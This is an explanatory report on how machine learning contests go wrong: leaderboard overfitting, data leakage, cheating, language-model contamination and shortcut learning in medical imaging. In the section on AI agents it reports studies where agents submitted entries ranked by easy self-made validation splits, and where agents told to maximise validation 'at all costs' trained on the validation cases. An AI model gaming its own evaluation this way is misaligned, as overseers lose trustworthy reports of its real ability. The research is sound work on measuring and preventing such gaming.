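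Near the end, Kooklan tried 20 small corrections, such as lengthening the fascicle readings from certain scanners by 3%. Only 9 of the 20 moved the private score in the same direction as the public score. The corrections that went into the final entry improved its public score by 0.00921 but made its private score slightly worse, by 0.00025.

Kooklan's score suffered more from another decision, which was to reject newer models for finding fascicles because they did worse on the public images. On the private images, the angles from these models would have improved the score by 0.005 in one comparison and 0.012 in another.

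The final entry's error rose from 0.239 on the public set to 0.276 on the private set, and the late corrections account for only about a quarter of that rise. Kooklan also ran another contestant's published program unchanged, and its error rose by almost as much. The private images may have been harder, or that program's author may have tuned it to the public set too. With so few images, the difference between public and private scores is a poor measure of overfitting unless someone traces the individual changes, as Kooklan did for this entry.

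Competitors can also overfit to a private test set if organisers keep reporting scores on it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) discusses this risk in connection with ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, which they acknowledged created a risk of overfitting.

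With only 100 tasks, the risk is considerable even before anyone adapts to the scores. If 10,000 independent entries could each solve half of such tasks on average, luck alone could raise the top score by up to 21 percentage points, by the winner's curse formula. Feedback could raise it further. The entries in the real contest surely resembled each other, which reduces the effect. The number of reported scores measures only exposure to this risk, not how far contestants had adapted to the tasks.

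### AI agents as contestants

AI agents can now write, run and revise contest entries with little human help. MLE-bench, which uses 75 old Kaggle contests, awards agents medals by comparing their scores with the human leaderboard. Agents usually set aside part of the training data as a validation set, use their scores on it to guide the search, and submit the candidate with the best validation score. The validation set takes the place of the public leaderboard, but without a daily limit on attempts.

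*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) reports that improving how agents search raised their medal rate on the easier MLE-bench contests from 39.6% to 47.7%. It also reports that the rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if the agents had chosen their final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. In many cases, then, an agent had produced an entry good enough for a medal but submitted a different one. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the highest test score is partly due to luck.

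Longer search can widen the gap between validation and test scores. Each new candidate is another chance for an accidentally high validation score, and the agent then builds its next attempts on the candidate that got it. In the systems that Toledo and colleagues studied, agents also computed their own validation scores and could split the data differently for each candidate, so a weak candidate could rank first because it had an easy split. Bugs could be worse than noise, and Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) mention an example in *AIRA2*. An error in the scoring code gave perfect validation scores on any data, after which no real improvement could take the lead. When they reproduced the older arrangement, the agents' test results peaked early and then declined.

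Their own system, AIRA2, divides the labelled data once, before the search begins. Agents train on 80% of it, another 10% guides the search, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final entry. The agents can't see the labels in the last two parts, and a separate process computes all the scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 MLE-bench contests and measured its average position on the human leaderboard, where 100% is first place.

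| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents compute their own scores | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| Fixed splits, hidden labels, separate scoring | 71.8% | 76.0% |

The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains than these averages imply, 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72.

Choosing the final entry by its score on the data that guided the search, rather than on unseen data, made only a marginal difference, and test results kept improving either way. If the agents had been overfitting to the search data, the first method should have done clearly worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline, which others had attributed to overfitting, came from noisy and inconsistent scoring. The older agents' trouble came mostly from luck and bugs, with little adaptive overfitting in the strict sense. Because the new setup changed the splits, labels and scoring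 together, it is unclear which change helped most. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that true overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that reusing validation data does so little harm because successful machine learning strategies can usually be described briefly, by a type of network, a training method and a few settings. Such a description is too short to capture the quirks of thousands of validation cases.

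In one experiment on eight datasets, an agent searched for a good model for up to several hundred rounds, seeing its validation score after each round. A second agent then summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and a fresh agent had to reproduce the result from only this summary and the training data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points in the searches.

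In a second experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each new model beat the best one so far, a stricter form of Blum and Hardt's Ladder. On data never used for feedback, its models did at least as well as those of an agent that saw full scores. Most of the detail in a numerical score apparently didn't help the search.

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their explanation fail. They gave agents the validation cases and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs", and some agents trained on those cases. At 38 of 102 points in these searches, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. A fresh agent with a 128-token summary failed to reproduce the validation result at all 38, and at only 6 of the other 64. The advantage had come from the validation cases, and the summary was too short to convey it.

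The smallest validation sets in the main experiments had 5,000 cases. Short descriptions protect much less when the set is small, because for a given description length, the possible gap shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. With the 103 public images of the ultrasound contest, the gap would be about seven times as large as with 5,000 cases. Kooklan's late corrections could also have been described in a few words, but most of them still failed to carry over.

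More recent tests of agents measure overfitting directly. For example, Bespoke Labs built AutoResearchExam, a set of 29 research tasks in which agents work for 24 hours to improve a validation score while the organisers track progress on a hidden test.

### Medals on MLE-bench and on Kaggle

Medal rates on MLE-bench have risen quickly. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, an online register of results, lists 16.9% for the best agent in the original paper and 77.78% for the leader in early 2026. These medals are not quite the same as Kaggle's, however, because MLE-bench often had to use a new test set taken from a contest's old training data. It compares an agent's score on that set with the scores that people got on Kaggle's private set.

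In *KompeteAI*, Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) compared MLE-bench results with Kaggle's by submitting agents' entries to Kaggle, which still accepts late submissions for some old contests. They ran each of six systems once. Two systems each won medals in 27% of the contests on MLE-bench but 13% on Kaggle, and another fell from 20% to 7%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 15 contests, so each of these systems lost two medals. The six systems together won 18 medals on MLE-bench and 9 on Kaggle, and only 3 of those 9 were in contests where the same system had also won a medal on MLE-bench.

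The agents received no feedback from either test set, so adaptive overfitting can't explain the difference. It more likely comes from differences in the test sets' difficulty or the kinds of cases they contain, although chance also matters with so few medals. The gap may be larger or smaller for the leading agents of 2026, which are much stronger.

Kulibaba and colleagues then tested agents on 11 contests from 2024 and 2025, and no agent won a medal. They point out that the human contestants used outside datasets and synthetic data and prepared their data extensively, which the agents could not match. The agents may also have had an advantage in the older contests if their language models had seen the data or the winning solutions during training.

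## Leakage: when the contest data give away the answers

A private test set can expose tuning to the public leaderboard, but it doesn't protect against a clue that runs through all of a contest's data. The 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, had such a clue. Siemens Medical Solutions asked contestants to find breast cancer on mammograms. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) describe in *Medical Data Mining* how they won after noticing that the patients' ID numbers predicted who had cancer.

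| Patient ID | Patients in the training data | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

A program that flagged every patient with an ID below 20,000 or between 4,000,000 and 4,870,000 would catch about 92% of the patients with cancer and wrongly flag about 10% of those without it, all without using any images. The pattern also held in the hidden test data. The team gave its program the patient ID along with the 117 measurements that Siemens supplied for each suspicious spot, and won both parts of the contest.

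Rosset and colleagues guessed that the organisers had merged records from several institutions, perhaps one that screened mostly healthy women and another that treated cancer. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to get more cancer cases. Either way, a new hospital would number its patients by its own system, and the program would lose whatever it had gained from the IDs.

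### What counts as a leak

Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the answer that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Which information is legitimate depends on how people will use the program. Rosset and colleagues suggest a test based on time. If the program has to answer at time t, everything it uses must have been known at t, and the true answer must become known only later.

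They had failed this test themselves in a project for IBM. The task was to predict which companies would buy certain IBM products in the coming year, using records up to the end of 2006. Adding text from the companies' websites seemed very useful, but the team could get only the current websites, and companies that had bought IBM's WebSphere software often mentioned it there. Those mentions appeared because of the purchase, so they could not have helped anyone predict it. The team removed the obvious product names by hand but could not rule out subtler clues.

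By the same test, the mammogram IDs were probably a leak, since patients seem to have received certain numbers because they had cancer. Using the IDs would have been legitimate if they had merely reflected regions with different cancer rates and doctors had planned to use the program in those regions. A pattern that is real but holds only where the contest's data came from is a different problem, called a shortcut.

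This kind of leakage is in the data before anyone submits an entry. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) calls it "static" and distinguishes it from "dynamic" leakage, in which contestants work out the answers from their scores, as in Blum and Hardt's attack with random lists.

### Why public and private scores rise together

Organisers usually create a leak before they split the data, so it raises both the public and private scores, and the problem appears only when a hospital uses the system.

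Suppose the file names in a contest reveal the answer for 60% of the scans, in the training data and in both parts of the test data. Entry A uses the file names where it can and reads the other scans with 80% accuracy. Entry B ignores the file names and reads every scan with 85% accuracy.

| | Public score | Private score | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 92% | 92% | 80% |
| Entry B | 85% | 85% | 85% |

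Entry A wins the contest by 7 percentage points but scores 5 points lower than B in the hospital. Its public and private scores are identical, so comparing them does not reveal the leakage. A larger test set would not help either, although it would reduce the effect of luck.

### How the answers get into the data

Most of the documented Kaggle cases come from Sculley and colleagues, who drew on more than a decade of the platform's contests. Their most extreme example is a 2021 contest run by Breakthrough Listen, a programme that searches for signs of extraterrestrial technology. Croft (2026) reports in *The Robots are Coming* that the programme added simulated alien signals to some of its radio telescope recordings, and that more than 750 teams competed to detect them. The organisers had processed the files in order of their labels and had not reset the timestamps, so contestants could easily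 tell from a file's timestamp whether it contained a signal.

Row order leaked the answers in TalkingData's 2018 contest on detecting advertising fraud. When several events had the same timestamp, those with a positive label always came after those with a negative one. In deployment, nobody could sort the events this way because the labels would still be unknown.

The simulated alien signals had a second flaw. The organisers had matched their average and spread to those of the background recordings, but the signal-generating code used 16-bit numbers, while the recordings used 32-bit ones. A 16-bit number is precise to only about three significant digits, so 0.1 becomes roughly 0.09998. This rounding changed the average and spread of every recording with an added signal by a minute amount, which was enough to separate those recordings from the ones without signals.

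Random shuffling, which is meant to remove clues of this sort, can also create them. Computers shuffle with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same shuffle. In Kaggle's 2023 contest on predicting how fast AI models run, contestants had to rank the running times in five sets of data, and the organisers had shuffled two of the sets with the same seed. Teams found they could improve their scores by applying the order from one set to the other. This would work if, say, both sets had started sorted from fastest to slowest, since the fastest item would then land in the same position in each.

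Information can also leak from outside the contest's files. In 2019, Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a contest to predict the time until the next "earthquake" in a laboratory model of a fault, using short stretches of its seismic signal. A research paper had already given summary statistics and a graph of the test data. In *Laboratory earthquake forecasting*, the organisers' account of the contest, Johnson, Rouet-Leduc and colleagues (2021) mention that the physicist who came second out of 4,521 teams had used figures from published work to adapt the training data.

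The winning team gained a similar advantage without the paper. It compared the training signals with the test signals, which contestants received without answers, and trained its programs on the parts of the training data that resembled the test. Johnson and colleagues call this data snooping, because it effectively turned the test set into another validation set. Someone forecasting real earthquakes has no recording of the coming months to compare with. Johnson and colleagues still saw value in the team's idea of relying only on signal features that stay stable over time, which researchers could identify by comparing different parts of the training data.

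The private test set worked as intended against ordinary overfitting in this contest. The best public error was 1.080 on the day before the deadline, while the winner's private error was 2.265, and some teams that had led the public leaderboard dropped in the ranking. The winning team climbed 355 places without ever having led. Part of its success may have come from fitting its programs to the whole test set, of which the public leaderboard covered only 13%. That would lower its private error without making its programs better at forecasting.

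Sculley and colleagues list many other leaks in contests run by competent, careful teams. File sizes, image aspect ratios and hand-drawn circles around suspicious marks on skin have given away answers. Some contests had near-copies of the same case in both the training and test data, and in others an old version of the private test set was still public.

### Accidents, exploitation and cheating

Contestants can benefit from a leak without knowing it exists. Rosset and colleagues found one in the other contest they won in 2008, which was run by INFORMS, a society for operations research. The task was to identify patients who had caught pneumonia in hospital. The organisers deleted the pneumonia codes from the hospital records, so if a patient had no other recorded condition, the record was still marked as medical but contained no diagnosis. Every such record in the test data belonged to a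 patient with pneumonia.

By the team's analysis, the leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the runner-up's complete entry and 0.88 for the winning entry. The team had deliberately given its program a feature that captured the leak, but the program also reached 0.88 without it, apparently because the features its software built automatically captured the leak too. Another team could have used the leak by accident, just by counting the diagnoses in each record.

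A suspiciously large gain from a small change can reveal an accidental leak. When Rosset and colleagues let a simple model treat the number of diagnoses as separate categories instead of a quantity, its AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.88. They consider unnoticed leaks the real danger, and in their experience many ordinary business projects have them too.

Contestants often exploit leaks knowingly, and they disagree about whether this is acceptable. Rosset and colleagues regard finding leaks as part of good data analysis, and they openly described the ones they had used. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) examined two Kaggle contests and found that competitors often exploited preprocessing leakage, in which a team uses the test cases to prepare its training data, for instance by scaling both with a common average. Teams can do this because Kaggle gives them the test cases without the answers.

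A contestant on Zindi, another contest platform, took a stricter view. In the forum post *Data Leak* (2020), the contestant reported a leak that gave correct answers for about 909 of 911 test cases, asked Zindi to remove the entry from the ranking, and then asked where to draw the line.

In outright cheating, contestants obtain the answers and hide that they have them. The best-known case on Kaggle occurred in a contest that PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, ran from December 2018 to March 2019. Contestants had to predict how quickly pets would be adopted, and the site planned to turn the best entries into tools for improving shelters' pet profiles. A team called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize.

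Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* is based partly on an interview with Benjamin Minixhofer, the Austrian teenager who exposed the team BestPetting. Minixhofer had come sixth and then volunteered to help the pet adoption site use the winning entries. He found answers to the test cases in BestPetting's code. The team had probably collected them from Kaggle or from the site's own pages. It had encoded the answers and hidden the decoding steps in functions with dull names such as "get_dict". It used a true answer for only one pet in ten to avoid a suspiciously perfect result.

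Minixhofer calculated that without the cheat the entry would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th. Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account. Correcting a tenth of the answers should close only about a tenth of the gap to a perfect score, raising 0.43 to about 0.49. One of the figures is probably wrong, though nobody disputes the cheating. In January 2020 the organisers disqualified the team, and Kaggle permanently banned the member it held mainly responsible. He apologised, said it was "never about the money but rather about the Kaggle points", and said he would return the prize money.

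Minixhofer found the cheat nine months after the contest closed, and only because somebody wanted to deploy the winning entry, which rarely happens. Scoring on the private test set could not have exposed the cheat, because the team had the answers. Kaggle's rules required winners to give their code an open-source licence but not to publish it, and he thought they should require publication too.

### Contamination

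Language models have made leaks through training data important too. These models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, which may include the data later used to test them. Researchers call this contamination. Because the answers come from the model's training rather than the contest's files, a contestant who builds an entry on such a model may not know about the leak, and even a careful check of the contest's own data would not reveal it.

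Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested, whether open or proprietary, showed "extensive detailed knowledge" of the contents of standard Kaggle test sets. They give no figures and don't describe how they tested the models, so it isn't clear how much this knowledge would raise a score. A model trained on the test cases without their answers has a smaller advantage than one trained on both. But Kaggle encourages contestants to share their code and ideas, so a model may also have been trained on a winning solution. This possibility makes the medals AI agents win on old contests weaker evidence of their ability.

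Contamination is difficult to tell from skill by the score alone. A model that passes an exam written for people may have learned the subject or seen the questions. One way to check is to publish only half of a test and compare the model's results on the two halves, as the FACTS Grounding benchmark allows. A model that does much better on the published half probably saw it in training. The comparison will miss contamination if the private half has leaked as well.

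Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet. The rule is very cautious, since some companies let customers opt out of having their inputs stored. But outsiders usually can't check what a company trained its model on, and they can't make a model forget a test it has seen.

### Do prizes make leakage worse?

The same Kaggle paper warns that open contests increase the risk of leakage, because teams will exploit anything that helps them on the leaderboard, knowingly or not. But it also argues that when thousands of teams examine the same data, they quickly find and share leaks, so every team can respond at once. Contestants do talk to each other, with a median of 1,400 forum messages per featured Kaggle contest in 2024.

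A leak is more likely to be reported when many teams find it. A team that reports a leak gives up an advantage that might have won it the contest. Suppose that each team that finds a leak independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. If 50 teams find it, at least one will almost certainly report it, but if only two do, the chance is 36%. A large field therefore protects well against obvious leaks, such as the timestamps in the alien-signal contest, but much less well against subtle ones that only a few experts find.

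Publicly reporting a leak doesn't remove it. If the organisers leave the data unchanged, every team can use the leak, so it no longer has much effect on who wins. But all the scores are then higher than the systems would achieve in deployment, and contestants may spend their remaining time on a clue that will be useless there.

The leak in the original test set forced Breakthrough Listen to replace its data and restart the contest partway through. Imran (2026) confirms in *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* that it withdrew the first version. This supports the argument that contests correct themselves, but Croft recounts that the winning entry after the restart exploited other subtleties in how the organisers had added the signals. Croft does not specify them, so they may or may not have involved the number formats. Croft concludes that the hard part was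 making artificial signals that carry over to real surveys, since astronomers have almost no real examples apart from spacecraft such as Voyager.

An experiment by Imran suggests that a program can depend heavily on how its training signals were made. Imran trained a basic detector from the contest on the replacement data, then added new signals to recordings that had none. The detector found 59% of signals of the familiar kind at about the usual brightness, but only 9% when they were much brighter, although brighter signals should be easier to find. The detector was not a winning entry, and Imran, unlike the organisers, did not readjust the recordings after adding the signals. That difference could explain some of the misses, but if so, the detector relied on the adjustment.

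Other cases also suggest that leaks are not corrected quickly. No rival exposed BestPetting before the contest ended. The Zindi contestant reported the leak a week before the end of a three-month contest, though only 28 people were active in it. Kaggle's staff also look for leaks before a contest opens. *Applications of machine learning in gravitational wave research with current interferometric detectors* (2024), which discusses two Kaggle contests in that field, describes how the staff examine the data to eliminate leakage. The contests with known leaks show that such checks can fail.

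Contests probably uncover more leaks than ordinary projects do, because prizes give contestants a reason to look for them, even if some keep quiet about what they find. The alternative is often a single team working on its own data, which may have no reason to look for leaks and no rivals to find them. But contests probably also make it more likely that the winner has used a leak. Users can benefit from the search, but they still have to check whether the winning entry relies on one.

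The share of contests affected by leaks is unknown. Kaggle has hosted more than 600 contests, but Sculley and colleagues give examples of leaks without counting them, and no one else appears to have published a count. Rosset and colleagues identify leaks in the KDD Cups of 2000, 2007 and 2008 and in the INFORMS contest. Kaufman and colleagues add controversies over an INFORMS contest in 2010 and a social network contest in 2011. Researchers wrote about these contests because someone had found a problem, so these cases don't show how common leaks are among all contests.

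Automatic searches could eventually provide a better estimate. *tsdataleaks* (2024) presents a program that looks for stretches of one data series that reappear in another, where the values that follow may reveal the ones to be forecast. In the yearly data of M1, an early forecasting contest, it found seven possible leaks, three of which would have helped someone win. Running it on many forecasting contests would give a minimum count for repeated data, but it would not find a misleading timestamp or a hidden file of answers.

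## Shortcut solutions: right answers for reasons that do not carry over

Even without leaks, a contest's data can contain a pattern that holds at the hospitals that supplied the scans but not where the winning program is later used. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Like a leak, it raises both the public and private scores.

Leaks and shortcuts are easy to confuse, but a leak can exist only if somebody already knew the answer, while a shortcut would exist even if nobody did.

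A system that predicts disease from the type of scanner is usually relying on a shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, the emergency department and the inpatient wards took portable chest X-rays on machines from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% of X-rays, against 33%). *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that a neural network could tell the two departments' X-rays apart every time. Staff know which machine they used before they know the diagnosis, so using it as a clue is not data leakage. The clue would be useless at a hospital with other machines. But if Mount Sinai used the program itself and never moved its scanners, the clue would stay valid and would not count as a shortcut.

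A ruler beside a skin lesion is also a shortcut. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairness in skin diagnosis, explains that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often beside cancers. Clinicians place the ruler before they have a biopsy result, but its presence reflects their suspicion. In a clinic that measures every lesion, or in photographs that patients take at home, a ruler does not help identify cancer.

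A circle drawn on the skin is a leak if a surgeon drew it after a cancer diagnosis to show where to cut, but it works like the ruler if a doctor drew it at the first examination because a mole looked odd. Sculley and colleagues list such circles among Kaggle's leaks. That is right for a tool that tells people whether they need to see a doctor, because no doctor has drawn on their skin yet.

Zech and colleagues mention a clue that is harder to catch, the chest drain. Doctors insert drains to treat pneumothorax, so a program meant to find new cases can instead learn to recognize patients who have already been diagnosed. Because hospitals everywhere treat the condition this way, the program could also score well on another hospital's archive by relying on the same clue.

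### A marker that works at one hospital

Suppose a small metal marker appears on 80% of sick patients' X-rays and 20% of healthy patients' X-rays at one hospital, but on half of each group's X-rays at a second hospital. A program that labels patients as sick whenever the marker appears, and healthy otherwise, would classify 80% of each group correctly at the first hospital. At the second, its accuracy would fall to 50%, which is no better than chance.

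Real entries would probably use the marker and the rest of the image together. Suppose that another program ignores the marker and classifies 75% of the sick and 75% of the healthy correctly at either hospital, and that a third combines both clues in the way that works best at the first hospital. If the two clues err independently of each other, the AUCs are as follows:

| Program | First hospital | Second hospital |
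|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Image only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Marker and image | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The combined program would win a contest on the first hospital's data by a wide margin. The second hospital would be better off with the program that came last, so the combined program would fall in rank there as well as in score. More training scans from the first hospital would only confirm that the marker is useful there. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* makes the general point that adding data does not necessarily help with shortcuts.

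### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues looked for this effect in 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's patient network. Their models were research models, not contest winners. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays separated sick from healthy patients about as well at Indiana, which had supplied no training images, as it did within either training hospital. Its AUC was 0.815 at Indiana, 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. Its AUC was 0.931 on the two training hospitals' test images combined, but the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 does not show that the network lost much of its skill at a new hospital.

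The AUC of 0.931 came from mixing X-rays from the two hospitals. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs behind it, the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without came from NIH. A program can get all of these pairs right by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays by hospital alone, ignoring the images, the AUC was 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right about more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both places. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

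Most of the score drop therefore came from inflated scores on data from the hospitals where the networks were trained. To see whether the shortcut also made networks worse at reading lungs, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
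|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every unequal division raised the score on X-rays from the training hospitals and lowered it on X-rays from Indiana. The rise is far too large to be chance. The fall is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and each score there could be off by about 0.09 in either direction. Still, the networks trained on the four unequal sets all scored lower at Indiana than the one trained on the balanced set, as expected if networks that can use the hospital as a clue learn less about lungs.

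The network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there but 0.717 at NIH, and the one trained only at NIH scored 0.750 there but 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither scored significantly lower at Indiana than at its own hospital. Differences in labelling may explain part of these drops, since Mount Sinai's labels also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

Pooling data from several hospitals can inflate a contest's scores in the same way. In the neck-fracture contest, if fracture rates differed between the twelve institutions, an entry could score higher on the private test set by recognising where a scan came from. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would remove that advantage.

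### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

The problem is worst when all the positive cases come from one source and all the negative ones from another. Researchers often combined collections this way early in the pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID-19 patients existed. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined what networks trained on such data had learned. These were again research models. Published papers usually explained how to build a network but didn't supply the trained one, so the team designed a typical network and made hundreds of variations, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

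The networks did well on held-out images from the same collection as their training data, but the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, reports that accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. The team then trained networks on a second collection, which seemed safer because all its images came from one region, and saw a similar drop.

Images from outside sources might simply be harder to classify, so the team also looked directly for the clues the networks were using. Maps of the most influential pixels highlighted the lungs in some images, but text, arrows or the corners in others. Swapping the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray affected the networks' performance. The choice of data mattered far more than the design of the network. DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, so the study is evidence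 of what would have happened in hospitals, not of harm to patients.

How people assemble a dataset seems to matter more than its subject. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single feature, such as sharpness or contrast. These networks could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

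### Skin cancer with the lesion hidden

For contest data, the best-studied case is skin cancer. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) began a series of annual contests in 2016 on analysing skin lesions in dermoscopic images, which are close-ups taken through a special magnifying lens. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, took 2,594 images from the 2018 contest and hid more and more of each one, in both training and testing. They also tested the ISIC-trained networks on 872 images from an atlas for teaching dermatologists. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, list the AUCs:

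| What the network could see | ISIC images | Atlas images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Black box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 |

Dermatologists who could see the lesion had an AUC of 0.67 in a separate test on 100 ISIC images. The comparison is rough because the images differed, but a network given only the edges of a picture should not come close to that figure.

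It is still unclear what information the model used there. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven possible clues by hand, including rulers, ink, hair and the dark corners that some lenses produce, and found that none was more than modestly correlated with cancer. They suspect subtle differences in equipment that people can't see. Some of the information may be legitimate, since surrounding skin can show sun damage and therefore hint at age. The largest lesions also needed larger boxes, which revealed something about their size, a real sign of melanoma. Whatever the model used worked as well on the atlas as on ISIC's own images, so either the two collections share the same bias or part of that information is legitimate.

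The experiment also can't show how much a network relies on the surroundings when the lesion is visible. A later test by Bissoto and colleagues comes closer. They replaced everything outside the lesion with an average background and trained new networks, which scored 0.815 on ISIC images. The surroundings therefore added about 0.05 to the score, which is enough to decide a contest but is a small part of the network's ability.

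Other studies add markings to images or strengthen the link between markings and diagnosis. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a study in which ink beside harmless moles led a model to call several of them melanomas. To reproduce that bias with ISIC data, *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) removed every benign image with surgical ink from the training set and duplicated the malignant ones, which suggests that ink was less strongly associated with malignancy in the original data. Rulers are also rare in the 2019 contest's data. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which presents a method for detecting shortcuts, counts 260 among 25,331 training images, or about 1%. At that rate, even perfect use of rulers could add only about one percentage point to an entry's overall accuracy.

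A shortcut can be a position in the image as well as a visible object. In ISIC's task of outlining lesions, most lesions lie near the centre of the picture. Many networks pad the image's edges with zeros, which lets them detect how close a pixel is to the border. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that such networks learn to treat everything near the border as healthy skin, so they make mistakes when a lesion reaches the edge.

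### How the ISIC entries behaved

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed the entries to the 2019 contest. The 25 best recognised 53% of melanomas in images with pen marks, against 71% in images without. If they had treated ink as a sign of cancer, they should have recognised more melanomas in the marked images. They did mistake slightly more harmless moles for melanoma when there was ink, 9.8% against 7.6%. Lesions that doctors mark may be unusual in other ways, but these figures don't fit a simple ink shortcut.

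The source of an image seems to have mattered more. In one group of images from the Vienna collection, the same 25 entries correctly identified 99.0% of moles but no melanomas. Combalia and colleagues attribute this to the uneven spread of moles and melanomas across the sources. The entries had probably learned that images from this source show moles, but the group may have contained very few melanomas.

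The 2019 organisers also tested entries on conditions that were absent from the training data, such as scars, eczema and infections. Contestants knew this and could answer "not trained". *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that 2,047 of the 8,238 test images showed such conditions. The top 25 entries correctly labelled 11% of them "not trained", about the same as choosing randomly among nine answers, and called 47.1% of them cancer. Most of those mistakes were diagnoses of basal cell carcinoma, which is pink, like scars and inflamed skin. Pinkness helps distinguish that cancer from the other seven training categories, but not from harmless pink conditions.

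This fits the definition of a shortcut, though the entries had no official training examples from which to learn better. In one comparison, dermatologists recognised 26% of the unfamiliar images and the algorithms recognised 6%. The contest's winner recognised only 1.6%, even though it had collected its own pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to help with such images. It won with a balanced accuracy (the average share correct across the nine categories) of 63.6%, which implies about 71% on the eight familiar categories.

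The 2018 contest had produced a result much more favourable to competitions. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a test set with 1,196 images from the sources that had supplied the training data and 316 from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, which had supplied none. Most of the 141 entries did worse on the outside images, but the top five all did better, and the winner's balanced accuracy rose from 87.5% on the familiar sources to 92.5% on the outside ones. Easier images can't be the whole explanation, since most entries did worse on them. Selection played some part, because the outside images counted towards the ranking and an entry that failed on them was less likely to win, which is useful to a hospital choosing a program.

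Outside images can't expose a shortcut that also works on them, though. If doctors in Turkey also measure the lesions that worry them, an entry that relies on rulers will do well on their images too. Recent papers therefore alter the images or supply data for altering them. *ICON decomposition* inserts artificial timestamps and microscope borders into ISIC images to check whether an audit detects a growing reliance on these additions. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) supplies hand-drawn outlines of the ink in the 2019 images. Researchers could use these to erase the ink and see whether an entry's diagnosis changes.

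### Whether competition adds to the problem

Networks can learn shortcuts without a competition. The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks came from ordinary research, and they learned shortcuts because training adjusts a network in whatever way reduces its errors on the training images. A contest adds another round of selection, because its ranking favours whichever of hundreds of trained programs makes the most use of every clue. Teams that spend months improving the third decimal place of their scores may also find weak clues that a research group would never look for.

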